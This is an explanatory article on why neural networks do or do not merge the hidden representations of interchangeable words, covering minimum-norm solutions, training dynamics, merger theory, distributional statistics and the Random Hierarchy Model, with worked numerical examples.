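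A task can require different outputs for different inputs and still leave open how a network arranges their hidden vectors. In one simulation, the researchers gave a network 16 items, each represented by a random input vector. The 31 outputs placed each item in a hierarchy. For example, a pea is alive and is a plant, but is not an animal. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items closer together in the hierarchy had more similar hidden vectors. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the similarities reflected both the hierarchy and the statistics of the input vectors. In a general solution, the researchers arranged the hidden vectors into the shape of an elephant, and the similarities no longer reflected the hierarchy.

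Even the minimum weight-norm solution merges only synonyms that occur in training. If "travelled" has a position in the input but never appears in the data, this solution places it at zero, together with "grabbed" and away from "went". The minimum representation-norm solution allows it to be anywhere.

The type of solution also affects comparisons between networks. Braun and colleagues simulated random walks in which the weights drifted while the output on the training data stayed correct. The correlation between the similarity matrices of task-agnostic networks fluctuated unpredictably, even when both networks computed the same function. The correlation between task-specific networks was stable, though it was imperfect when the networks were of different task-specific types. A low correlation between two networks' word groups is therefore weak evidence that they solve a task differently.

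### What generalisation and noise favour

In the three-word task, merging synonyms does not improve performance on new data, because the error depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same in the separated and merged solutions. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that a network can reach the lowest possible error on a second data set with task-agnostic representations. Good generalisation in their networks is therefore no evidence of whether the hidden vectors of synonyms are close.

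The same goes for robustness to noise in the input. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the expected loss increases by

(σ²/2) ‖W₂W₁‖²

and this again involves only the product.

Noise in the weights is different. With a suitable scaling of the noise, the expected loss on P training examples is

(1/2P) (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + constant)

where the columns of X are the training inputs. The readout multiplies any error in the first layer, and the hidden vector multiplies any error in the readout, so large values magnify errors. In the three-word example, the part that depends on the solution is 4 for the separated synonyms and 2.83 for the merged ones, about 29% less. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this loss, which means that robustness to noise in the weights does require a task-specific representation.

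To test whether this also holds for nonlinear networks, the researchers trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The units were ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. When training started from small weights, the similarity matrix reflected the digit classes. The picture of two elephants came from such a network, after an optimisation procedure changed its hidden activity while keeping the predicted labels fixed.

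Keeping the labels is easier than keeping the exact outputs, because the scores can shift without changing which is highest. The researchers therefore also made changes that preserve the outputs exactly. They increased the weights into a unit and reduced the weights out of it by the same factor, added nuisance neurons, or duplicated units and halved their outgoing weights. They also altered the weights on input directions that the training images never use. Such changes were enough to make the similarity matrix task-agnostic.

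They then added noise to networks trained from eight random starts. With almost no noise, none of the changes increased the test error. Noise in the images harmed only the networks with altered weights on unused input directions. Noise in the weights harmed the networks with rescaled, nuisance or duplicated units more than the originals, though the harm was smaller with duplicated units because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. Nuisance units cause harm because noise makes their outgoing weights nonzero, which lets their arbitrary activity reach the output.

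The elephants show that such a representation can exist alongside correct classification. They aren't evidence that ordinary training would produce one, because it took a procedure designed for the purpose to create them. Braun and colleagues are equally cautious about the opposite conclusion, describing a preference for robust, low-norm solutions as a bias that some training methods have and that needs to be justified case by case.

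### Does training lead to small weights?

The theory covers every optimum, but gradient descent is more likely to reach some than others. **Weight decay**, a common training method, adds a penalty on the squared weights, which favours the merged solution in the three-word example. Small starting weights can have a similar effect, because training then tends to build up few directions beyond those needed to reduce the error.

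This reply has good support for linear networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs that small starting weights lead to simple solutions in several linear models, but calls the corresponding claim for deep networks in general a conjecture.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, find another pressure in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small random batches of examples. To a first approximation, SGD minimises

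average loss + η × average ‖∇ℓ‖²

where η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on a single example. They prove that all minima of this combined quantity in their deep linear networks have the same pattern of similarities, up to an overall scale. This holds even for networks with different widths and depths. Yet almost all minima of the ordinary loss lack this property. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) illustrates the result with two linear networks trained separately on differently transformed MNIST images, whose layers all became aligned.

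The three-word example shows how the extra term can merge synonyms. Suppose that the targets contain random errors with variance σ². For a network that fits the correct values, the average squared gradient is

4σ² (average ‖h‖² + ‖w‖²)

Minimising this favours short hidden vectors, so "moved" and "went" merge as before. If σ is zero, however, the gradient is zero at every exact solution, so the term does not distinguish between them. Ziyin and Chuang assume noisy targets, whereas the answers in bAbI's task 6 contain no errors. They also do not prove that training reaches the minimum of the combined quantity, which they analyse.

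With ReLU units, training can miss the minimum even when the starting weights are tiny. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, analyse two-layer networks whose inputs are at right angles to one another, as one-hot words are. For two words with the target 1, the minimum total is again 2.83 if one unit handles both, and 4 if each has its own unit. But a unit can help with a word only if its random starting weights give that word a positive value, so which words share a unit depends partly on chance.

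In larger vocabularies, units activate one after another, and each fits roughly half of the remaining words whose targets have the same sign. If the halves were exact, 64 synonyms would form groups of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Words in the same group would have identical hidden vectors, and the vectors of different groups would be at right angles. The squared weights would total about 36, compared with 16 if all the words merged and 128 if none did. Town and colleagues prove that the total is typically within a constant factor of the minimum. A single unit is likely to cover all the words only if the number of units grows exponentially with the number of words. Their theorem requires non-zero targets, so it does not apply to words like "grabbed".

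*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a similar result for regression on high-dimensional data. In its model with two ReLU units, gradient descent ends close to the minimum-norm solution but cannot match it exactly.

Weight decay does not guarantee full merging either. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer ReLU networks with a penalty on the squared weights. These networks can have spurious minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss even though better solutions exist. Such minima become a negligible fraction of all minima only in extremely wide networks. For n examples whose input vectors are at right angles, the required width is on the order of 2ⁿ, or roughly four billion units for 32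 words. Even then, training from small weights can end in a spurious minimum.

These results suggest that a nonlinear network will often merge some synonyms and keep others separate, depending on its starting weights. The result would look much like a partial grouping that reflects meaning.

### Fractured representations

Researchers have found cases where training deeper networks produced little of the expected sharing. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that conventional training tends to produce fractured entangled representations, in which the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms (fractured) and mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with each other (entangled). Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent factors separate.

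Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so one can display any hidden unit's activity across all inputs as an image. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked while an evolutionary algorithm modified the underlying networks. Kumar and colleagues converted this network to a standard layered form, gave it new random weights and trained it with SGD to draw the same skull.

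The two pictures looked identical. Left-right symmetry appeared in the evolved network's early layers and persisted, but in the SGD network it appeared only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing a single weight in the evolved network usually altered the skull in an orderly way, such as by opening its mouth, whereas similar changes in the SGD network distorted it.

Mirror-image pixels are like synonyms here because the skull is nearly symmetric, so they need nearly the same colour. The SGD network produced matching outputs for them through different internal activity, as in the separated solution for "moved" and "went". Rotating the hidden space did not remove the disorder, so the choice of axes does not fully explain it.

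It is less clear how far this generalises. The comparison involves a few pictures, each of which was a network's entire training data, and people selected the evolved networks over many generations. Kumar and colleagues do not blame SGD alone, citing an earlier experiment in which evolution towards a fixed target picture also produced bloated networks. They also think training on many related examples might unify a fractured representation.

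Their evidence from language models is weaker because it consists of errors in behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. These words should be interchangeable for counting, so the model did not treat them as functionally equivalent. It may have had separate counting mechanisms, or one mechanism that handled some of the words badly. GPT-4 no longer made the error, but its internal mechanisms could have either merged or come to cover more cases.

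Later work suggests that the network's structure affects the features it learns. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of an evolved network, randomised the other weights and trained it with a standard optimiser. Some symmetric features then appeared in the hidden layers. They also trained dense networks while repeatedly removing units whose activity nearly duplicated that of another unit in the same layer. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more symmetric.

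To score such networks, Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three test pictures, while their method scored above zero with the same number of weights. The score peaked at a particular depth for each picture. Because the score measures how well a picture keeps its object when the weights change, the symmetric features are more direct evidence of sharing.

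A training objective can also favour regular representations explicitly. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, add a second network, an autoencoder, which tries to compress and reconstruct the hidden activity of the first. The first network's loss becomes

task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. A network trained this way drew almost the same butterfly as one trained normally, but its hidden activity was visibly more regular.

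They also tested the method on division modulo 97. With weight decay alone, one network answered at least 99% of its training problems correctly in under 1,000 steps, but needed about 79,000 steps to do as well on new problems. Regular patterns developed gradually in between. With the added pressure, the median network needed about a twelfth as many steps to reach 99% on new problems. Weight decay can thus reorganise a network long after it has fitted its training data, so the groups one finds may depend on when training stops. The regular patterns accompanied good generalisation here, which is compatible with Braun and colleagues' result that a function that generalises well can also have an irregular representation.

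*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that unified representations are rare among those that solve a problem, because they must satisfy demanding constraints. This is true of the three-word example, where merging requires d to be exactly zero. But rarity alone does not make a solution unlikely. Ziyin and Chuang's theory predicts that SGD will favour aligned solutions, even though these are just as rare among the minima of the ordinary loss.

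The argument from small weights does not apply directly to Duneau's quantum model. Each of its boxes is a unitary matrix, whose squared entry sizes always add up to its number of rows. The boxes for "moved" and "went" have a total of 4 whether they are identical or as different as possible, so merging them does not reduce that total. Training could still favour a merger in some other way, for example through the angles that define the boxes.

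## Why do interchangeable words merge during training, and why do some stay apart?

Merging synonyms lets a network use smaller weights, but that doesn't explain how training brings their representations together. In their theory of merging, van Rossem and Saxe follow a pair of representations through training and calculate how far apart they end up. That distance depends on whether the two items ever need different outputs and on where the representations happened to start. Two synonyms can therefore merge in one network and stay apart in another that is just as accurate.

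### Two ways to correct an output

Suppose "went" and "journeyed" should both produce the output 1, and the readout adds a word's two coordinates. "Went" is at (1, 0), so its output is already right. "Journeyed" is at (0.6, 0), so its output is 0.6. Raising the readout's first weight from 1 to 1.67 would correct "journeyed", but the output for "went" would then be 1.67. Moving "journeyed" to (1, 0) corrects its output without changing the output for "went", and gives the two words the same vector.

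If "journeyed" starts at (0, 0.6) instead, training can raise the readout's second weight to 1.67, which doesn't affect the output for "went". Both outputs are then correct while the vectors are still at right angles. With no error left to reduce, training doesn't move them closer.

Gradient descent adjusts the vectors and the readout at the same time, so real training falls between these two cases. How far interchangeable words merge depends on how much of the error changes to their vectors correct before the readout corrects the rest.

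### The formula for the final distance

The theory covers two input sequences and every continuation that follows both of them in the training data. It assumes that the two representations are close enough for the readout to be roughly linear between them, and that they move only directly towards or away from each other. Let D be their squared distance. Let S be the readout's sensitivity to the difference between them, which is the average squared difference between their outputs divided by D. With D₀ and S₀ as the starting values, the final squared distance is

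D = A_high/2 + √(A_high²/4 + A_low²)

where

A_high = D₀ − K S₀

A_low = √(K × average squared difference between the correct outputs)

The constant K is Nτ_y/τ_h, where N is the number of shared continuations, and τ_h and τ_y measure how slowly the representations and the readout change. K is large when representations adapt quickly compared with the readout. It also grows with N, because moving one representation can correct the outputs for many continuations at once.

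A merger means that D ends at zero, which requires two things:

- A_low = 0, so the correct outputs are identical after every continuation.
- A_high < 0, so the initial distance is small enough relative to the initial difference between the outputs.

If A_low is 0 and A_high is −0.5, the formula gives a squared distance of −0.25 + 0.25 = 0, and the pair merges. If A_low is still 0 but A_high is 0.75, it gives 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75, and the pair stays apart even though the task never requires the network to tell the two items apart.

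According to the equations, training never changes D − KS. For two synonyms, D and KS shrink by equal amounts until one reaches zero. If D reaches zero first, the representations merge. If S does, the readout no longer responds to the difference between them, and the distance stops shrinking. The table shows both outcomes for K = 1, along with a pair whose correct outputs differ by 0.5.

| Correct outputs | D at the start | S at the start | A_high | D at the end | S at the end |
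|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Identical | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Differ by 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

The condition on outputs applies to the training data, which may not cover the whole task. If every training question were about Eric, replacing Bill with Clara in a story would never change a correct answer. The two names would then meet the condition, although task 6 distinguishes them.

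Under the formula, words that require different outputs can also nearly merge. With A_low = 0.5 and A_high = −10, the final squared distance is only about 0.025. A strongly negative A_high is more likely when two words share many contexts, so words that differ in only a few contexts could end up almost identical, separated only by a very sensitive readout.

### Merging in a network that tracks parity

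To test the theory, van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent network on the streaming parity task, in which a network reads zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd. A recurrent network updates one hidden vector after each symbol, and theirs had 100 hidden ReLU units and a linear readout. They trained it on every sequence up to length 10 for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), using stochastic gradient descent from small random weights, without weight decay or momentum.

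The researchers treated the hidden vector after each sequence as a state of an automaton, and counted two vectors as one state if they were almost identical. At first there were few states, because small weights put all the vectors close together. The automaton then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training sequence, which amounts to memorising the data. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once the number of states was finite for sequences of any length, the network also became perfectly accurate on long sequences, in tests of up to 10,000 symbols.

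All 103,460 merged pairs agreed on every future output. If the mergers had been random, about half would have disagreed. But much of this agreement follows from the network's accuracy. Two sequences with the same hidden vector get the same output after any continuation, so a network that fits its training data cannot have merged two sequences that have different outputs after the same continuation in that data. The pairs that didn't merge are a better test of the theory, because accuracy alone doesn't determine which synonyms stay apart.

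There were many such pairs, so the final automaton had far more than the two states that parity needs. A standard algorithm for removing redundant states (those with identical future outputs) reduced it to those two. So the network had learned the right rule, but with several representations for each answer.

The theory predicts some of this redundancy. Suppose that each application of the recurrent layer initially shrinks distances by a factor G, which is below 1 for small weights. The second merger condition then becomes roughly

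C < N × G^(n − m)

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture, m is the length of the shorter sequence, and n is the length of the shortest continuation, which is 0 here. Longer sequences start closer together because the layer has shrunk their distance more often. They have fewer continuations in the data, but this matters less if G is small. When two sequences of equal length each get one symbol longer, N roughly halves, whereas G^(−m) grows tenfold if G is 0.1. As predicted, mergers began only above a certain length. Even above it, some pairs that agreed on all outputs stayed apart, possibly because they never came close to each other during training.

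The condition also implies that mergers need enough data and small enough initial weights. The researchers varied both and found a sharp boundary between networks that kept a complete tree and were at chance on sequences of length 100, and networks that were always right. All of these networks had fitted the training data, so training accuracy would not have shown which had merged their states.

The basic formula has synonyms moving steadily closer, so it doesn't explain why the tree forms first. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore extended the model so that one representation can move faster than the other, which lets a pair drift apart before it merges. Longer sequences pass through the recurrent layer more often, so their vectors should change faster. In the experiment, pairs that differed more in length were more likely to separate before merging. The average distance between representations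 never fell, so the later mergers were not just a general contraction.

Merrill and Tsilivis described a similar effect in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022). They trained recurrent networks on seven simple formal languages and kept training after the networks had learned them perfectly. The extra training let them extract an automaton from fewer examples. They attributed this to vectors for the same state converging to a single point.

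### Rich and lazy training

The parity theory grew out of an earlier version, presented in *When Representations Align* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2024), for networks that process a whole input at once. That paper splits a network into an encoder, which turns inputs into representations, and a decoder, which turns representations into outputs. Its formula for the final distance is the same, except that A_low is also proportional to the distance between the two inputs. This version applies directly to a network that receives single one-hot words, which are all equally far apart.

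If the initial weights are small, A_high is close to zero and the final distance is close to A_low. The representations then reflect the differences between the correct outputs. If the initial weights are large, A_high dominates, and the distances mostly reflect the random start. Van Rossem and Saxe connect these two cases to a distinction that is common in the theory of deep learning:

- In **rich** training, the hidden representations change substantially and adapt to the task.
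- In **lazy** training, they barely change, but many tiny weight changes add up to a large change in the output.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference with a network of 200 hidden units trained to imitate a network of three. Only the multiplier on the output varies. When it is 0.1, the hidden units' weights grow and cluster around the directions that the smaller network uses. When it is 30, the weights hardly move, even though the error falls. A large multiplier makes training lazy because tiny weight changes are enough to correct the output.

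Many networks fall between the two extremes. According to *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), changing the overall scale of the initial weights and their relative scale across layers moves a network along a continuum between these extremes, and intermediate settings sometimes generalise best.

Van Rossem and Saxe tested the effect of initial weight size on XOR, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) share an output, as do (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both pairs merged in a 20-layer network with small initial weights, but neither merged when the initial weights were large.

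In another test, a five-layer network received an image of a blurred dot and an instruction to report either its horizontal or vertical position. When its initial weights were small, the network lost the position it did not have to report, so dots that differed only in that position got nearly the same representation. With large initial weights, it kept both positions. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) describes a similar contrast between rich networks, which ignored irrelevant inputs, and lazy ones, which kept high-dimensional representations determined by their starting weights. Only the rich networks gave correct outputs in a region left out of the training data.

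Even in a richly trained network, a tight group may not reflect what the task requires. Small initial weights place all representations close together at the start, so two words can be similar because training has not yet separated them. Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, show how this can happen. They trained networks on sequences of numbers that included special tokens. For some of these tokens, the answer was a sum to which each token contributed a fixed amount. For others, each combination had a random answer that the network had to memorise.

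With very small initial weights, the vector w of a token s at first changes according to

dw/dt = r (P − u) M

Here r is the token's frequency, P is the distribution of correct answers over the sequences that contain it, u gives every answer the same probability, and M depends on the later layers. Training therefore pushes two tokens with the same P in the same direction, whether or not they are interchangeable. The tokens for the memorised answers all had the same P, and their vectors stayed very similar even though the task distinguished them. The networks also learned these answers more slowly than the sums. The tokens for sums differed in P, and their vectors soon spread out in numerical order.

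In task 6, about half the answers are "yes", and most words probably occur with each answer about equally often. In a network like theirs, P − u would be close to zero for nearly every word, so we could learn little about the task from an early group of words. The vectors of rare words also change more slowly because their frequency r is lower. Yao and colleagues add that small initial weights made the vectors linearly dependent (they occupied only a few dimensions) but not identical. In such a network, a high cosine between two words is therefore weaker evidence that they have merged than a distance near zero.

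### How one synonym class could become two

The merger theory may explain why the movement verbs in Duneau's model form two groups, but her bAbI study did not test this.

Suppose that "moved" and "went" form one group, and "travelled" and "journeyed" form another. Pairs within a group start with the values in the first row of the table, and pairs across groups start with the values in the second row. The verbs within each group then merge, but the two groups remain separated by a squared distance of 0.75. These numbers are geometrically consistent, and they describe a network whose readout initially responds to differences within each group but not to the gap between the groups. Training does not close the gap because it never causes an error.

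In this example, all four verbs have the same correct outputs and could have exactly the same statistics. Only the starting values determine which verbs end up together. Different random starting values could produce other groups, or a single group.

Word frequency also matters in the theory. If we treat the stories around a word like the continuations of a sequence, a rare verb has a smaller N than a common one, and its A_high is less likely to be negative. Rare synonyms should then stay apart more often, which fits the greater variation among the "drop" verbs. A merger may therefore require identical answers and still depend on word frequency, which is incidental to the task, so the task, the data and the training dynamics can all contribute to the same group.

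The theory may not fully apply to Duneau's model. Her verbs are rotations, which cannot shrink towards zero as vectors can. The closest equivalent of small initial weights would be angles near zero, which would start all the verbs close to the identity and to each other. Duneau also trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, whereas the theory describes plain gradient descent. She kept the parameters from the epoch with the best validation score, which could have come before slowly merging verbs had finished merging.

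### Objections to the theory

The theory describes two nearby representations and ignores everything else in the network, so its predictions for three or more items can contradict each other. It might predict that A merges with B and B with C, but that A and C stay apart, which is impossible. Van Rossem and Saxe had to correct for such conflicts when they predicted the distances between 100 handwritten digits. Their predictions correlated with the distances in trained networks at 0.70, but only at 0.51 without the pairs that showed the same digit. They see no clear way to extend the theory to larger datasets.

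The theory also assumes that the encoder and the readout are smooth and flexible enough to change freely. This assumption worked well for a 20-layer network, but only in its later layers, because the representations in the early layers were too far apart. A two-layer network was not flexible enough. When it learned XOR from small initial weights, only one of the two pairs merged, although the theory predicted both would. A shallow network can therefore keep synonyms apart for reasons the formula does not include.

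Smoothness seems to matter less. When van Rossem and Saxe added a sudden jump to the readout of the parity network, training became noisier but states still merged. They also got similar results with a different activation function and on tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states.

Shared parameters are a more serious problem for the theory, which treats the two representations and the readout for each continuation as separately adjustable. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so a change that moves one representation also moves many others. The same applies to Duneau's model, where all the movement sentences share the boxes for "to".

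The theory also leaves out regularisation and noise. In the second row of the table, the readout stops responding to the difference and the distance stays at 0.75. Weight decay would continue to shrink that distance, because no error opposes it. Random variation between batches can also weaken the influence of the initial weights. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) argues that the irreversibility of training helps erase information about those weights, so separately trained networks can reach matching representations, but it also proves that weight decay can prevent such a match. A network trained with noise or weight decay may therefore merge synonyms that the formula would keep apart, but its representations may still differ from another network's.

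The evidence that merging occurs in transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, is mixed. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction modulo 96 and found no clear merging in its hidden representations. In its attention matrix, which controls how much each position draws on the others, the number of distinct states rose and then fell, as in the parity network. But this result depended heavily on the threshold for treating two nearby states as one. A much larger or smaller threshold would have given either a single state or the maximum number throughout training. If synonyms do merge in a transformer, the merging may show up in how it attends to the words and not in the words' vectors.

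## Can word statistics alone produce the same groups?

A network can learn to group "moved" with "journeyed" without seeing any questions or answers, just by predicting text in which the two words occur in the same contexts. Such groups often match the ones that suit a task, sometimes because the text and the answers depend on the same hidden categories. The groups don't match when words with the same contexts need different answers, or when words that need the same answers have different contexts. A difference in context involving the word "back" might explain why Duneau's model has two groups of movement verbs, even though the verbs in both groups need the same answers.

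### Counting contexts

In the 1950s, the linguist Zellig Harris argued that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. **Distributional learning** uses this idea to infer how similar two words are in meaning from the contexts they occur in. The simplest version counts neighbouring words.

*Deconstructing bAbI Task 1* (2016) lists the five patterns for movement sentences in the first of the original bAbI tasks. A person "moved to", "travelled to", "journeyed to", "went to" or "went back to" a place. According to *bAbI tasks*, the documentation of the program that generates the stories, the program picks at random among the patterns that fit. Suppose that each pattern occurs 100 times and that four people are equally common as subjects. Suppose also that there are 100 sentences like "Mary grabbed the milk" and 100 like "Mary dropped the milk". The words directly before and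 after each verb then have these counts:

| Verb | Each of the four names, before | "to", after | "back", after | "the", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moved, travelled, journeyed (each) | 25 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| went | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| grabbed, dropped (each) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If each verb's counts are treated as a vector with one entry per name, "moved" and "journeyed" have a cosine of 1, as do "grabbed" and "dropped", while "moved" and "grabbed" have a cosine of only 0.2. The counts therefore separate movement verbs from object verbs, as task 6 does, even though they involve no questions. The exception is "went", whose cosine with "moved" is 0.77, mainly because only "went" occurs before "back".

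The popular method word2vec learns a short vector for each word by predicting its neighbours. In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that one version of it implicitly factorises a table of such statistics. If w is the vector of a word and c the vector of a context word, training aims for

w · c = log [P(c | w) / P(c)] − log k

Here P(c | w) is the probability of finding c near the word, P(c) is how common c is overall, and k is a setting of the training procedure. The right-hand side depends on the word only through its contexts, so two words with the same context probabilities have the same targets, even if one is much rarer. For the five movement patterns, counting only the next word, the logarithm for "to" is 0.22 with "moved", "travelled" and "journeyed", but −0.47 with "went". The logarithm for "back" is 0.92 with "went" and minus infinity with the others, so training pushes "went"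 away from its synonyms.

Word classes emerged from text prediction long before word2vec. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in simple sentences built from 29 nouns and verbs. The input vectors were all at right angles to one another, so they contained no information about word classes. Elman then averaged the network's hidden activity for each word and clustered the averages. Nouns separated from verbs, and within the nouns, living things separated from objects. When he replaced "man" with the invented word "zog", without further training, "zog" took up a similar position to "man". The network had learned these classes because they help to predict the next word, which is also a task, though a different one from answering questions.

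### A grammar with known synonyms

Nobody has a complete list of the synonyms in natural text, so it is hard to tell whether a network has found the right ones. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial tasks with known synonyms. A program starts from an answer and expands it in L rounds. In each round, it replaces every symbol with one of m possible sequences, each made of s symbols from a vocabulary of size v. The researchers draw these production rules at random, but no sequence can come from two different symbols. The m sequences that can replace the same symbol are synonyms. The network receives only the final string and must predict the answer.

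Here is a small example with two rounds. The first round turns the answer into a pair of hidden symbols:

- yes → AB, AC or BA
- no → CA, CB or BC

The second round turns each hidden symbol into a pair of letters:

- A → pq, qr or pp
- B → rp, qq or rr
- C → qp, pr or rq

For example, "yes" may become AC and then "pqrq". The pairs "pq" and "qr" are synonyms even though they differ in both positions. The groups can be found by counting but not from spelling. The table shows the result of sorting all 54 possible strings by their first two letters.

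| First two letters | Share of "yes" | Third letter is p / q / r |
|---|---|---|
| pq, qr, pp (from A) | 100% | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 |
| rp, qq, rr (from B) | 50% | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |
| qp, pr, rq (from C) | 0% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Synonyms have identical rows because, once the program has chosen A, the choice among "pq", "qr" and "pp" affects nothing else. Any statistic that relates the pair to the answer or to the rest of the string is therefore the same for all three. When the rules are random, different hidden symbols usually have different statistics, so clustering pairs with similar statistics can recover the groups.

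Cagnetta and colleagues show that gradient descent can perform this count. They analyse a two-layer network that sees only the first sequence x of each string, encoded as a one-hot vector. All the weights into the hidden units start at 1, and the weights out of them are random and fixed. After one step of gradient descent, the activity of a hidden unit for x has changed in proportion to

Σ a_α [N(x, α) − N(x)/n_c] / P

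The sum runs over the n_c possible answers α, and a_α is the unit's outgoing weight for α. N(x, α) is the number of training examples with both x and α, N(x) is the number with x, and P is the total number of training examples. With enough data, synonyms have the same counts, so their hidden activity changes by the same amount.

### How many examples this takes

In a small training set, chance differences can hide the pattern. If "pq" occurs 20 times and its true share of "yes" is 50%, the observed share will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Errors of this size can make synonyms look different or unrelated sequences look alike.

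Cagnetta and colleagues estimate when the pattern becomes detectable. Relative to the average, the true differences between groups have a typical size of √(mv/m^L), while the sampling noise is about √(n_c mv/P). The two are equal when

P = n_c m^L

With eight answers, eight rules per symbol and three rounds, this is 8 × 8³, or 4,096 examples. If each rule produces two symbols, there are about 16.8 million possible strings, so the network would need to train on only about 0.02% of them.

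In their experiments, deep convolutional networks needed about this many examples to learn the task, while two-layer networks needed an amount proportional to the number of possible strings. Deep networks in the lazy regime, where hidden representations barely change, also needed far more data than those that learned features. The researchers suggest that the formula gives a plausible order of magnitude for natural data too. For CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, reasonable guesses for m and L give between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need.

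To find out whether the networks had grouped the synonyms, the researchers measured the sensitivity of each layer f:

sensitivity = average ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / average ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²

Here x′ is the string x with all its sequences at one level replaced by synonyms, and y is another string from the data. A sensitivity near 1 means that replacing synonyms changes the representation as much as changing the whole string, and 0 means the representation stays the same. Sensitivity and test error fell at about the same training-set size. From the second layer on, the representations were insensitive to swaps between the lowest-level synonyms, and those in deeper layers were also insensitive to swaps at higher levels.

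These networks grouped synonyms because of statistics in the training data, but the task produced those statistics. "Pq" and "qr" had the same correlation with the answer because the answer depended on A, not on how the program spelled A. In such a case, it makes little sense to ask whether the data or the task caused the group.

A task can also lack this trace. Suppose we keep the same six pairs of hidden symbols but change their answers:

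- yes → AB, BC or CA
- no → BA, CB or AC

The strings "pq" and "qr" are still task-equivalent, and the set of strings is unchanged. But every two-letter beginning now leads to "yes" 50% of the time, so counting answers reveals no groups. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed such correlations at every level of their tasks, deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of possible strings. This was especially clear when the vocabulary had more than two symbols. A task can therefore make words equivalent without giving gradient descent a usable signal that they are.

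Task 6 falls in between. The word "went" alone is almost no help in predicting whether the answer is "yes". But when the question is "Is Bill in the kitchen?", "Bill went to the kitchen" and "Bill journeyed to the kitchen" both make "yes" more likely, and to the same extent. The verbs share a correlation with the answer, but only in combination with the person, the place and the question. Circuits like Duneau's combine these parts from the start, which may make the correlation easier to use.

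### Finding synonyms without answers

The last column of the table shows that the hidden groups also affect the text itself. One could discover A, B and C from the third letter alone, without seeing any answers. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) studies how much text this takes.

Korchinski and colleagues first analyse a direct method. For each sequence, it counts how often each symbol occurs in a neighbouring sequence. It clusters the sequences with similar counts, replaces each sequence with the name of its cluster, and then repeats this on the shorter string. They prove that the method recovers all the hidden symbols below the answer from about vm³ strings, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of levels. The proof assumes that all permitted sequences are about equally common and that different groups have sufficiently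 different contexts.

Predicting individual symbols requires more data. To learn a group high in the hierarchy, a model has to relate it to a symbol at the bottom, with several random choices in between. Each choice the model has not yet resolved multiplies the required data by about m, bringing the total to about vm^(L+1). Relating groups to other groups at the same level avoids this growth.

This led the researchers to examine data2vec, a method in which a network learns to predict its own internal representations. A student network receives a text with some symbols hidden, and a teacher network receives the complete text. The student learns to predict the teacher's internal activity at the hidden positions. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's, so what the student has learned gradually becomes part of what it has to predict. Korchinski and colleagues argue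 that the student first groups the lowest-level synonyms, then uses these groups to find the next ones, and so on. They assume that gradient descent picks up any correlation large enough to detect. Earlier work on the model supports this assumption but does not prove it for data2vec.

They trained data2vec on strings with four levels and a vocabulary of 16 symbols, hiding 15% of the positions. They then froze the network and trained a small classifier on its output to predict the answer. The number of strings needed grew roughly as m³, with a fitted exponent of 2.8. For a network of the same design that predicted the hidden symbols themselves, the number grew as m⁵. Raising m from 3 to 7 should multiply the required data by about 13 for data2vec and 69 for symbol prediction.

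The researchers also measured a synonym clustering score, which compares how much two kinds of swap change the network's hidden representations:

- A synonym swap resamples every production rule at one level. The string changes, but all the hidden symbols above that level stay the same.
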